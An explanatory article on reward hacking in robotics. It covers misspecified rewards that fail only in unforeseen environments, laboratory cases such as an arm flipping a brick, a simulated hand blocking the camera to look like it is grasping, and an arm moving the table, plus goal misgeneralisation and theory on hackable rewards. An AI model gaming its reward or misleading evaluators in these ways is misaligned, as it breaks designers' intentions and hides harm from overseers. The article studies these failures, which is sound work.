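# Reward hacking in robotics: rewards that fail only in environments the designer did not foresee

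## What a misspecified reward is, and what counts as an edge-case environment

For many robots, an engineer writes a reward function, which is a rule that scores the robot's behaviour, and a planning or learning program looks for the behaviour with the highest score. Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, happens when the robot collects reward through behaviour the engineer did not want. Sometimes this shows on the first day of testing. In other cases the robot behaves well everywhere the engineer tries it, and the fault in the reward function shows only when the robot reaches a place nobody had thought about.

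### A robot that carries cups

A household robot that carries used cups from the living room to the kitchen sink has a policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, such as turning left, slowing down or opening the gripper. It may learn that policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning, or compute its movements with a planner. Its environment is everything about the task except the reward, including the layout of the flat, the furniture, the people and pets, and how slippery the floor is.

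Features are the measured quantities that a reward function weighs, such as the time a trip takes or the distance to the nearest person. The simplest reward functions multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) write this as r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ), where ξ is the robot's trajectory, φ(ξ) lists the feature values along it and w lists the weights.

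Suppose the cup robot gains 100 points for each cup it delivers, loses 1 point per second, and loses 10 points whenever it passes within half a metre of someone. This is a proxy reward, which the designer gives the robot in place of the true reward, the one that would express what the designer wants in every environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe the designer as knowing the true reward only implicitly and having to turn intuition into numbers. In their household example, the designer has to make trade-offs between avoiding walls and furniture, giving fragile objects more room, and keeping a comfortable distance from people, especially from their heads.

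A proxy reward is misspecified when it differs from the true reward in a way that changes the best behaviour in some environment. Many differences are harmless, such as doubling every weight, which changes the scores but leaves the best behaviour the same.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, sorts current rewards by source: formulas over measured quantities, judgments that a program learns from examples of success and failure, and large pretrained models that write reward code or score camera images directly. A trained network that produces the reward is called a reward model. A reward from any of these sources can omit something that matters, and the robot is then not penalized for neglecting it. For example, a simulator can compute the distance between a cup and a sink from their positions, but it needs other evidence to tell whether the cup is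 clean.

### Designing a reward by trial

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes how engineers design rewards in practice, whereas textbook treatments of robot planning usually take the reward as given. The engineer picks a few environments that seem representative, called design environments (or training environments in many papers), and adjusts the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. When further testing turns up a new environment where the robot does something bad, the engineer adds it to the set, revises the reward to suit the larger set, and resumes testing. For a self-driving car, this process may never end, because the car can still meet an unforeseen road layout or traffic situation in its deployment environments, the ones it encounters after release.

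Ratner and colleagues report that changing a reward to correct a robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks its behaviour in another, so the engineer has to revise the reward many times. This process corrects only the errors that somebody runs into. Between failures, the robot optimises its current reward as if it were the true one.

He and Dragan call the environments that prompt a revision edge cases, and define them as those "where the current proxy reward leads to high regret". Regret is the true score of the best possible behaviour minus the true score of the behaviour that scores highest under the proxy. Suppose that in every flat the designer tried, going round a seated person added four seconds to the cup robot's trip. The detour lost four points and passing close lost ten, so the robot took the detour. Then a customer's flat has a narrow hall where the detour takes fifteen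 seconds. Passing close now loses fewer points than the detour, so the robot brushes past the person's knees. If the designer would have accepted a delay of up to a minute, the true penalty for passing close was 60 points, and the regret in this flat is 60 − 15 = 45. The penalty of 10 was wrong from the start, but in all the earlier flats it produced the same trips as a penalty of 60.

Edge-case environments typically look harmless, as the narrow hall does. In a simplified driving simulation, He and Dragan tested a program that proposes new environments to the designer. They rated each road's difficulty by how close the other vehicles and traffic cones were to the car. Roads rated "easy" still exposed faults in the reward, and the car crashed on one fairly empty road with two human-driven vehicles. Crowded roads tended to produce no failures, probably because earlier revisions of the reward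 had already dealt with crowding. An engineer who tests only difficult roads will therefore miss some faults.

An environment is an edge case only relative to a particular reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely by comparing two reward functions, a true goal and a proxy goal, in one layout of a task. The layout is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal under the proxy is also optimal under the true goal. It is "distinguishing" by a margin C if at least one policy that is optimal under the proxy falls more than C short of the best true score. In the paper's example, a mouse is in a maze, the true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner where the cheese usually lies. A maze with the cheese somewhere else separates the two goals, and it may well be easier,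 with a shorter route to the cheese. A different proxy, such as one that rewards reaching anything yellow, would have different distinguishing layouts.

The words "at least one policy" matter because several behaviours can tie for the highest proxy score, some harmless and some not. A robot that happens to settle on a harmless one will pass a test in an environment that could have exposed the fault.

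A reward can be right in the design environments and wrong elsewhere in at least three ways.

- **Something that matters was absent, so the designer left it out.** Ratner and colleagues give the example of a car whose designer worked in clear weather and never specified that it should slow down on a wet road; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a ground robot that meets lava after its designer had considered only grass and dirt.
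- **No design environment tested a trade-off between features.** The cup robot's penalty for passing close to people had only ever competed with a four-second delay.
- **Two features that always went together come apart.** Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, imagine a cleaning robot with a reward for minimising visible clutter. In a bare test flat where the right cupboard is the only hiding place, "out of sight" and "put away" amount to the same thing, and a flat with a sofa separates them.

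Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use "negative side effect" for harm caused by a reward that leaves out something important. They reserve "reward hacking" for rewards that an agent can game, for example when correlated features stop being correlated. Other authors use "reward hacking" for both.

Changing the weights can fix the cup robot's penalty, but it can't fix the reward for the car on the wet road if that reward has no feature for the state of the road. He and Dragan assume that some setting of the weights gives the desired behaviour in every environment, and they let the designer add features along the way. The design environments may also fail to show whether the list of features includes everything the reward needs.

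### Failures that look the same from outside

Bad behaviour in a new environment is weak evidence of a bad reward. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot instructed to find a cup, wash it and put it away. Its gripper closes and misses the cup. The miss alone does not identify the cause, because the robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen a poor grasp, or moved too late. He and Dragan avoid this problem by assuming that the robot's model of the world is right and that its planner works, which leaves only the reward to blame. Someone investigating a real accident cannot make these assumptions and must rule out several other explanations.

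**Perception errors.** Many mobile robots map their surroundings with a laser scanner. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlassGuard* that the laser light can pass through glass, leaving the pane off the robot's map. A robot that drives into a glass door may have a good reward that heavily penalizes collisions, but no sign that one is coming. Rerunning the trip with a correct map would show whether the reward or the robot's perception was at fault.

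A misspecified reward is hard to separate from a perception error when the reward itself depends on perception. In the lava example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer trains a program to recognise grass and dirt, then defines the reward on that program's output. When the terrain is lava, the program returns a meaningless label, which produces an arbitrary reward. A reward model that scores camera images has the same weakness because it recognises the scene and scores it in a single step.

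A learning robot may do badly under its reward because it has not yet found the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool, gives a clear example. The learner moves on a five-by-five grid, where the goal is eight steps from the start and the nearest of two pits is four steps away. Reaching the goal earns +10, each ordinary step earns −0.1, and falling into a pit ends the attempt. The program discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, as is common, which makes reaching the goal worth 6.38 at the start.

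Jueng changed the reward for entering a pit from its usual −10 to +5, and the learner ended in a pit in all ten runs. This was a failure of learning, though Jueng at first took it for reward hacking. The best policy under the edited reward still goes to the goal, because a +5 pit is worth only about 4.0 at the start, less than the goal. The learner did not find that policy because the pit is closer and ends the attempt, so it seldom reached the goal. When Jueng raised the pit reward to +20, the learner again ended in a pit in all ten runs, but this was now the best policy under the reward as written, since the pit was worth 16.86 at the start. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Pit-seeking is a failure of learning below that value and the result of a misspecified reward above it, though the behaviour looks the same to an observer.

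Jueng could tell the two apart because a computer can work out the optimal policy for a 25-square grid exactly. Nobody can do that for a walking robot or a car, so many reports of reward hacking rely on a judgment that the odd behaviour scores higher than the intended one. The diagnosis also holds for only one environment. If we extend Jueng's arithmetic to a larger grid, with the goal fifteen steps away and a pit still four steps away, the goal would be worth about 3.85 at the start and the +5 pit about 4.0, so the pit would be the better choice. The reward is therefore misspecified even though it is harmless on the small grid, and the larger grid is an edge case for it.

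In **goal misgeneralisation**, the reward is correct, but the policy has learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still skilfully avoiding enemies and obstacles.

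*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three objectives: the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they write down, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. Reward misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the design objective and the system's behaviour. To count as goal misgeneralisation, the system must also remain competent. Shah, Varma and colleagues exclude an agent that got stuck when they turned its view upside down, because it had lost its abilities and was not pursuing a wrong goal.

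An agent's score on the written reward usually shows whether that reward is misspecified. The CoinRun agent scores badly in the new levels, whereas a robot with a misspecified reward scores well while doing harm. The remedies differ too. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun problem without changing the reward, by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. With a misspecified reward, extra training environments only give the robot more practice at the wrong behaviour, unless somebody notices and changes the reward.

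It can still be hard to tell afterwards whether the reward was wrong or the agent learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The model could have learned a wrong goal from good ratings, or the raters may have favoured such answers because they were told to put helpfulness first. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations, because they don't know how the raters would have scored the answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a related problem with their own remedy, which trains the agent on layouts that distinguish the true goal from a proxy. The remedy needs a correct reward in those layouts, and they concede that rewards may be misspecified in such corner cases.

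Most robot learning starts in simulation, where a learner can exploit errors in the simulated physics. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it into the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. Rewarding seekers for finding hiders was reasonable, but the physics was wrong, and the trick would not work on a real floor.

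Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments but call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment together define the task. In an early version of the hide-and-seek game, the playground had no edge, and the hiders won by picking up a wall and running away behind it for ever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area, so the flaw could be classed as either kind. In another case, from StarCraft II, the classification depends entirely on which fix the researchers chose.

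Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, also count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem was the designer's wrong assumption about the physics, which the simulator bug only exposed. A designer can make the same sort of mistake about real streets, for instance by assuming that traffic-routing software has no security holes. Krakovna and colleagues observe that such assumptions mostly concern details that never occurred to the designer.

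## Case reports from robot laboratories

In several of the best-known laboratory cases of reward hacking, the robot misbehaved in the environment where researchers were training it, so they saw the problem early and could work on it. These are not edge-case failures, but they still show in detail how a reward can fail to match what its designer wanted. Fewer cases involve a reward that worked only because of a condition the reward did not include, such as a table that stays still, and these are less well documented.

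### Failures in the training environment

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, the arm never learned the task, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingertips close to the first brick and 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table.

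The researchers meant the 0.25 to reward grasping, assuming that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. While they were still working on the rewards, the arm flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward, because the program was measuring from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues, who retell the case, identify that point as the brick's underside, which is off the table once the brick is upside down. The choice of point matters only when the brick turns over, because in a level lift every point on the brick rises by the same amount.

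The two accounts differ slightly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for the height of the brick's underside while the arm is not touching the brick. The reward table in Popov and colleagues' paper has no such condition and uses height as the sign of a grasp. Both teams worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the later account may draw on details that the paper leaves out. Alternatively, the printed table may show the reward after it was corrected.

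Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence and a video, and do not describe how they fixed it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stack would specify that the top face of the red brick is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. The finished controller stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

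Even with a better reference point, the 3-centimetre rule relies on the table being nearly empty. If a ramp stood next to the bricks, the arm could push the first brick up it and earn the grasping reward with its fingers open. This would be a true edge case, and an experiment with only two bricks on the table could not reveal it.

Popov and colleagues encountered two more failures while designing the rewards. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the early rewards but was no good for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Like the behavior of Jueng's pit-seeking learner, the second failure could be a fault in the reward or in the learning. In the most generous version of the published reward, an arm that holds the brick just above its target earns at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over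 an attempt, while controllers that stack reliably earn more than 100. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, an arm that never stacks under those values has not learned the best policy. Earlier values, which the paper does not list, may have made holding on the better choice.

The researchers also found a way to do without the intermediate rewards that had caused the trouble. They began each training attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm often started close to success and a reward for the finished stack was enough. However, this method needs a trained controller or a human demonstrator.

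In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, a program learned a reward for grasping from human choices. Evaluators watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. They saw the scene from a single viewpoint. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object, although a side view would have clearly shown a gap between them.

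The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Krakovna and colleagues point out that additional human feedback can correct errors in a learned reward. More feedback from the same camera would probably not have helped here, because the evaluators would have kept preferring clips in which the hand blocked their view.

Another failure occurred in PAIRED, a method Dennis and colleagues published in 2020 that was supposed to generate useful training environments. It trains two copies of an agent, the protagonist and the antagonist, together with an adversary that sets the conditions they face. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This difference estimates regret, with the antagonist standing in for the best possible agent, which nobody has. The adversary was meant to find conditions that the antagonist could handle and the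 protagonist could not yet, so that the protagonist always had something to learn.

In a robot-control task studied by Dharna and colleagues, an adversary could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. Its reward measured only the gap between the scores of two agents, one of which was called the protagonist. The adversary appeared to tell the agents apart, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist. This widened the gap but made the test unfair to the protagonist, and the training did not work. The researchers report no fix and never fully established how the adversary distinguished the agents. One possibility is that the two had begun to move through different positions, which revealed which one was which.

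The last case in this group comes from electronics. Bird and Layzell (2002) configured a physical circuit board with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a set of designs and keeps the ones that score best. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, running at 25,000 cycles per second. To make the problem hard, they removed the capacitors that normally set the frequency. Their scoring rule gave credit for producing any measurable signal, matching the target frequency and keeping the frequency steady.

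One circuit got a near-perfect score, but when the researchers connected an oscilloscope, they saw a signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used its metal tracks as an antenna and amplified radio waves from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio waves were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

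A longer sample would probably have exposed the fluctuation, though Dharna and colleagues do not report what, if anything, Bird and Layzell changed. The scoring rule failed on the bench where the circuit evolved, so this is not a reward that worked first and failed later. But the failure depended on equipment outside the experiment. In a room without PCs, the circuit would have had nothing to amplify, and the algorithm would have had to find another solution.

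### Rewards that depended on an unstated condition

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released for other researchers to use. In one of them, FetchPush, an arm has to push a block across a table to a target position. According to the current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Push*, the arm receives a reward of 0 for every step in which the block is less than 5 centimetres from the target and −1 for every other step. An attempt lasts 50 steps, or two seconds, and the gripper stays shut so that the arm has to push.

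The developers also supplied a version that gives partial credit for getting closer. OpenAI's announcement, *Ingredients for robotics research*, encouraged everyone to use the simple version, which the developers considered more realistic for robotics. A reward this simple avoids the mistakes in the Lego arm's intermediate rewards, but it still does not specify how the block should get to the target.

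In the same year, a user named Chopra reported on GitHub that a trained arm was getting the block to the target by moving the table. The program measures the positions of the block and the target in coordinates that do not move with the table, so when the table shifts, the block moves with it and the target stays where it is. The reward would be right if the table were bolted to the floor, because the arm would then have to push the block. In the simulation the table could move, though the designers presumably did not intend this.

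Chopra's arm had learned through hindsight experience replay, which may have contributed to this behavior. The method treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to move the block to wherever it ended up. If the arm accidentally knocked the table and the block moved, the method would store that attempt as a good way to get the block to its new position.

FetchPush is a borderline example of an edge-case failure. As far as the record shows, nobody moved a working reward to a new environment. The designers presumably had a fixed table in mind, but they built an environment in which the table could move. An arm that happened to learn to push the block would have passed every test in the same software, because the reward at the target is 0 however the block gets there. Krakovna and colleagues make the related point that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one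 would miss. A reward that has worked for years can therefore fail in an unchanged environment when someone installs a better learning algorithm.

The developers could have fixed the problem by anchoring the table, or by measuring the block's position relative to the table and letting the target move with it. The Farama Foundation's published version history lists corrections to the starting state and to how the task resets, but doesn't mention the table, and it remains unclear whether anyone changed it.

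The humanoid that slid on its hips is a better match. The benchmark task is to make a simulated two-legged robot move forward as fast as possible. Such tasks commonly end an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that engineers include this cutoff to save computing time and make learning more stable. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and spend the rest of the attempt thrashing on the ground and losing points for wasted energy. The learning algorithm would then rate the ten good seconds poorly because the total was low.

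Batra and colleagues developed an algorithm, published in 2024, that collects many different ways of moving instead of looking for a single best one. It sorts them by the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. The researchers had assumed that a share of zero for both feet was impossible, since a walking robot has to put its feet down. When they removed the height cutoff to see what would turn up, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with almost no foot contact.

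A reward for forward speed does not require a robot to use its feet or stay upright. The cutoff, which ended an attempt when the robot fell, had imposed that requirement, although engineers had added it for a different reason. Anyone who read only the reward formula, or tested the robot only with the cutoff in place, would have missed this. Outside the simulator, a fall does not end the attempt. A robot trained with the cutoff would probably not start sliding after release, because it never had the chance to learn how. But a robot that keeps learning or planning in use, with the same reward and no cutoff, could discover sliding.

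The case has two weaknesses as evidence. Batra and colleagues were looking for unusual movements, so they saw the slide as a surprising success. They also report no speeds. Sliding became possible once the cutoff was gone, but we don't know whether it scored higher than walking, so the reward may not have been misspecified.

Other experiments provide some support. A different algorithm produced a six-legged robot that turned upside down and travelled quickly without its feet touching the ground. In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for the horizontal speed of their centre of mass, hoping they would walk, but got tall, rigid ones that fell over. Because the problem recurs across such experiments, Dharna and colleagues conclude that it is not specific to one type of algorithm. However, Sims's creatures failed in the environment where he bred them, so, like the Lego arm, they are not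 an example of a reward that fails only in an unforeseen environment.

The most expensive machine in these cases was a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. DeepMind researchers and physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a controller to keep the plasma stable, which had taken the physicists years with conventional methods. The controller held the plasma for two seconds, but it did so partly with coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, who had also worked on the Lego arm, described this in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote.

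The physicists recognised the danger because they knew what the coils were for. They were impressed by the result but asked the team not to use that strategy again, in case something broke. The team retrained the controller without access to the extra coils, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without the strain. This fix prevents one way of damaging the reactor, but unless the team also added a penalty for strain, the reward would still not penalise other damaging strategies.

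A reward that covers only the plasma would be adequate on a machine that never wears out, or in a simulation that omits wear, but it fails on real coils. In this respect the tokamak resembles the car from the first section whose designer never thought about wet roads. It is weaker evidence than the humanoid that a reward can fail late, because Riedmiller describes only what happened on the reactor and mentions no earlier setting where the same behaviour was harmless.

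### How researchers collect these cases

Five of these cases appear in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Ten of the anecdotes come from public sources such as papers, interviews and blog posts. The other 16 include new material from the people who did the work, sometimes about experiments whose set-up had already been published. Researchers usually share such stories by word of mouth, and the editors wanted to replace this hearsay because nobody knows how accurate it is.

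The way they gathered the stories affects what readers can infer from them. They asked on social media and among their professional contacts for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also wrote to researchers who they thought had a good story or who had already told them one, for instance at a conference. Then they selected and edited the stories. Krakovna and colleagues built their earlier collection from existing lists and contributions from other researchers, and it had around 60 examples by April 2020.

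One well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of failure can happen, and the details often reveal the mechanism. Neither collection shows how often it happens, because nobody has counted how many robot rewards researchers wrote in the same period and how many of those worked as intended. It would also be a mistake to compare types of reward by the number of anecdotes about each, both because those counts are missing and because researchers may be more likely to report failures they find funny.

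A call for surprising stories brings in striking cases and leaves out dull ones, which makes failures look more dramatic than they usually are. Many failures also never reach print, because an experiment that does not work is hard to publish and the team may just move on to something else. Dennis and colleagues described PAIRED in 2020, but the details of its failure on the robot task first appeared in the 2026 collection, after the editors had asked for stories.

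The collections also contain only failures that somebody caught; without the extra check, a failure enters the literature as a success. The radio circuit scored almost perfectly, and Bird and Layzell found the problem only when they looked at its output on another instrument. The plasma controller looked successful to anyone who did not know the coils.

Few of these cases involve physical robots. Of the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, only the claw, the humanoid and the PAIRED trial concern a robot task in the ordinary sense, and the claw and the humanoid existed only in simulation. The radio circuit and the tokamak were real hardware, but neither is a robot. The Lego arm and the FetchPush arm, from other sources, were also simulated.

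Late failures are probably also under-represented because laboratory projects often train and test a robot in the same environment and end when the results are good. To find a reward that works in one environment and fails in another, researchers have to run the robot again under different conditions, as Batra and colleagues did when they removed the cutoff. They have little reason to do this once a robot works, so the small number of such cases in the collections is weak evidence that such failures are rare in use.

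## Theory: why good behaviour in tested environments does not settle the reward

There are few recorded laboratory cases of a reward that worked in one environment and failed in another, but simple arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. A test shows which behaviour scores highest in one environment, but many different reward functions can favour that same behaviour there and different behaviours in the next environment.

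### A delivery robot on a campus

Suppose a robot carries parcels between university buildings. Its proxy reward is −(seconds) − 3 × (metres of grass). The true reward is −(seconds) − 8 × (metres of grass) − 10 × (metres of wet floor). The designer set the grass penalty too low and never thought about wet floors, where the robot can skid.

In the design environment, the robot can follow a road for 20 seconds or take a 12-second shortcut over 4 metres of grass. After release, it encounters two new environments, each with a 20-second road and a different alternative.

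| Environment | Route | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design environment | Road, 20 s | −20 | −20 |
| Design environment | Shortcut, 12 s, 4 m of grass | −24 | −44 |
| Wet corridor | Road, 20 s | −20 | −20 |
| Wet corridor | Corridor, 15 s, 3 m of wet floor | −15 | −45 |
| Small lawn | Road, 20 s | −20 | −20 |
| Small lawn | Shortcut, 10 s, 2 m of grass | −16 | −26 |

In the design environment, the road scores highest under both rewards. In the wet corridor, the robot leaves the road because doing so scores 5 points higher under the proxy, and its regret is 25. On the small lawn, it takes the shortcut, with a regret of 6.

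The designer's test could not have exposed either fault. The tested shortcut saves 8 seconds over 4 metres of grass, so the robot avoids it under any grass penalty above 2 points per metre. No tested route had a wet floor, so the weight on wet floors could be anything, even a bonus. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for the rewards that fit the available evidence equally well. Here the set contains every reward that combines a grass penalty above 2 points per metre with any weight on wet floors, including both the proxy and the true reward.

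More tests help only if they include lawns where the two rewards disagree, which depends on how many seconds a shortcut saves per metre of grass. Both rewards favour the road below 3 seconds and the shortcut above 8, so even a thousand tests on lawns outside that range would all go well. The small lawn exposes the fault because its shortcut saves 5 seconds per metre. If the designer tested that lawn and raised the penalty to 6, the robot would still misbehave where a shortcut saves 7 seconds per metre.

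The robot also gives little warning before it fails. The same error in the grass penalty causes no regret where a shortcut over 10 metres of grass saves 29 seconds, because the robot keeps to the road. Where the shortcut saves 31 seconds, the robot crosses the grass and the regret is 49.

Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable reward in the feasible set. The delivery robot would then stay off grass and wet floors whenever a road was available, which would prevent both failures. But unless the designer capped the penalties, it would also take a road that was ten minutes slower to avoid crossing one metre of grass. Inverse reward design, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies a related kind of caution.

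### Changes to a reward that are always safe

Some differences between two rewards are harmless in every environment. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified them for the case in which an engineer adds rewards to guide learning. The engineer may multiply the reward by a positive number, and may also add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′. Here Φ(s), called a potential, is a number the engineer assigns to each state of the robot and its surroundings, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The robot collects the bonus as it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses it if it returns, so it cannot gain by going in circles.

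In a lecture on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. A seemingly helpful bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal means that a move forward earns 2 points while a move back loses only 1, so without discounting the bicycle does best by going back and forth for ever. Subtracting 3 points for each move back removes this gain. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered the problem in 1998, when they rewarded a learning program for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

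The faulty bonus would have done no harm on a one-way lane, where the bicycle cannot turn back, so an open field is an edge case for it. Ng and colleagues proved that only added rewards that come from a potential are safe in general. Parr (2024), in the university lecture *Shaping*, says that for any other added reward, some task exists in which it changes the best policy. That task may be one that no robot would ever meet.

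Popov and colleagues rewarded their Lego arm again at every step for grasping the brick, which is not the safe form, and at one stage the arm learned to hold the brick and never stack it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two forms on a humanoid robot. The safe form made learning only slightly faster, but it was much less sensitive to how heavily the engineer weighted the added terms.

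The theorem guarantees that adding a potential to a correct reward as guidance does not change which behaviour is best. But a potential cannot correct the delivery robot's reward, because the missing grass and floor penalties depend on the route. Without discounting, a potential adds the same total to every route between the same two doors.

### Hackable and unhackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising a proxy reward can lower the true reward. They call two rewards hackable in a given environment if some policy π scores lower than another policy π′ under the first reward but higher under the second. In symbols, J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, any change that improves the proxy score leaves the true score the same or better.

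Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Whenever this proxy scores one set of cleaned rooms above another, the higher-scoring set is worth at least as much to the owner.

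The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first robot scores 1 under the proxy and the second only 0.9 on average, but the owner gets 1 point from the first and an average of 1.9 from the second.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions randomly, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant, meaning that it gives all policies the same score. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.

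The proof is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start of a run. Suppose two rewards agree on the best policy and the worst one. The robot can achieve any average score in between by choosing between these two policies with a weighted coin. Under the true reward, another policy might score as much as a coin that picks the best policy 70 per cent of the time, but under the proxy only as much as a 50 per cent coin. A 60 per cent coin is then worse than this policy by the true reward and better by the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, and then the rewards rank all policies alike. Policies that choose afresh at each step need a separate argument, but the result is the same. It still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or policies that are almost free of chance.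 If the robot has only a finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

All of this applies to one environment at a time. When the delivery robot can choose only between the road and the tested shortcut, its proxy and true reward rank every mixture of the two routes identically, so they are unhackable. The same two rewards are hackable at the wet corridor, so even a full proof that the proxy is safe in the design environment would not have shown whether it was safe there.

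The definition is strict, since a single misranked pair of poor policies makes a proxy hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the robot's existing software. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to what a robot's owner would worry about.

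### Rewards that a program infers

Some engineers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward from demonstrations. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards are consistent with various kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and human comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They assumed unlimited data, so the remaining ambiguity does not come from a small sample. Much of it is harmless for a robot that stays in the same environment. For example, all the rewards that fit a complete optimal policy have the same best policies there.

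This changes when the robot moves to an environment with different dynamics, meaning that the world responds differently to its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. The following two rewards fit their example:

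- **Reward A** gives +1 for any move to the right, including diagonal ones, and −1 for any move to the left.
- **Reward B** gives −1 for a move straight right and +2 for a diagonal move to the right. On the left the signs are reversed.

On the slippery floor, an attempt to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Under both, an attempt to go left earns −1, and attempts to go up or down earn 0. We therefore can't distinguish A from B using any demonstration on this floor. On a floor with good grip, where the robot always moves in the direction it attempts, it goes right under A and left under B.

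Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that wherever the dynamics differ from those of the tested environment, rewards that fit the evidence can give an action any average value. Skalse and Abate measured how much such rewards can disagree on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that the disagreement can reach 1 even when the dynamics differ only slightly and in a single state. A simulator always differs a little from the real world, so these results apply to a robot that learns its reward in simulation.

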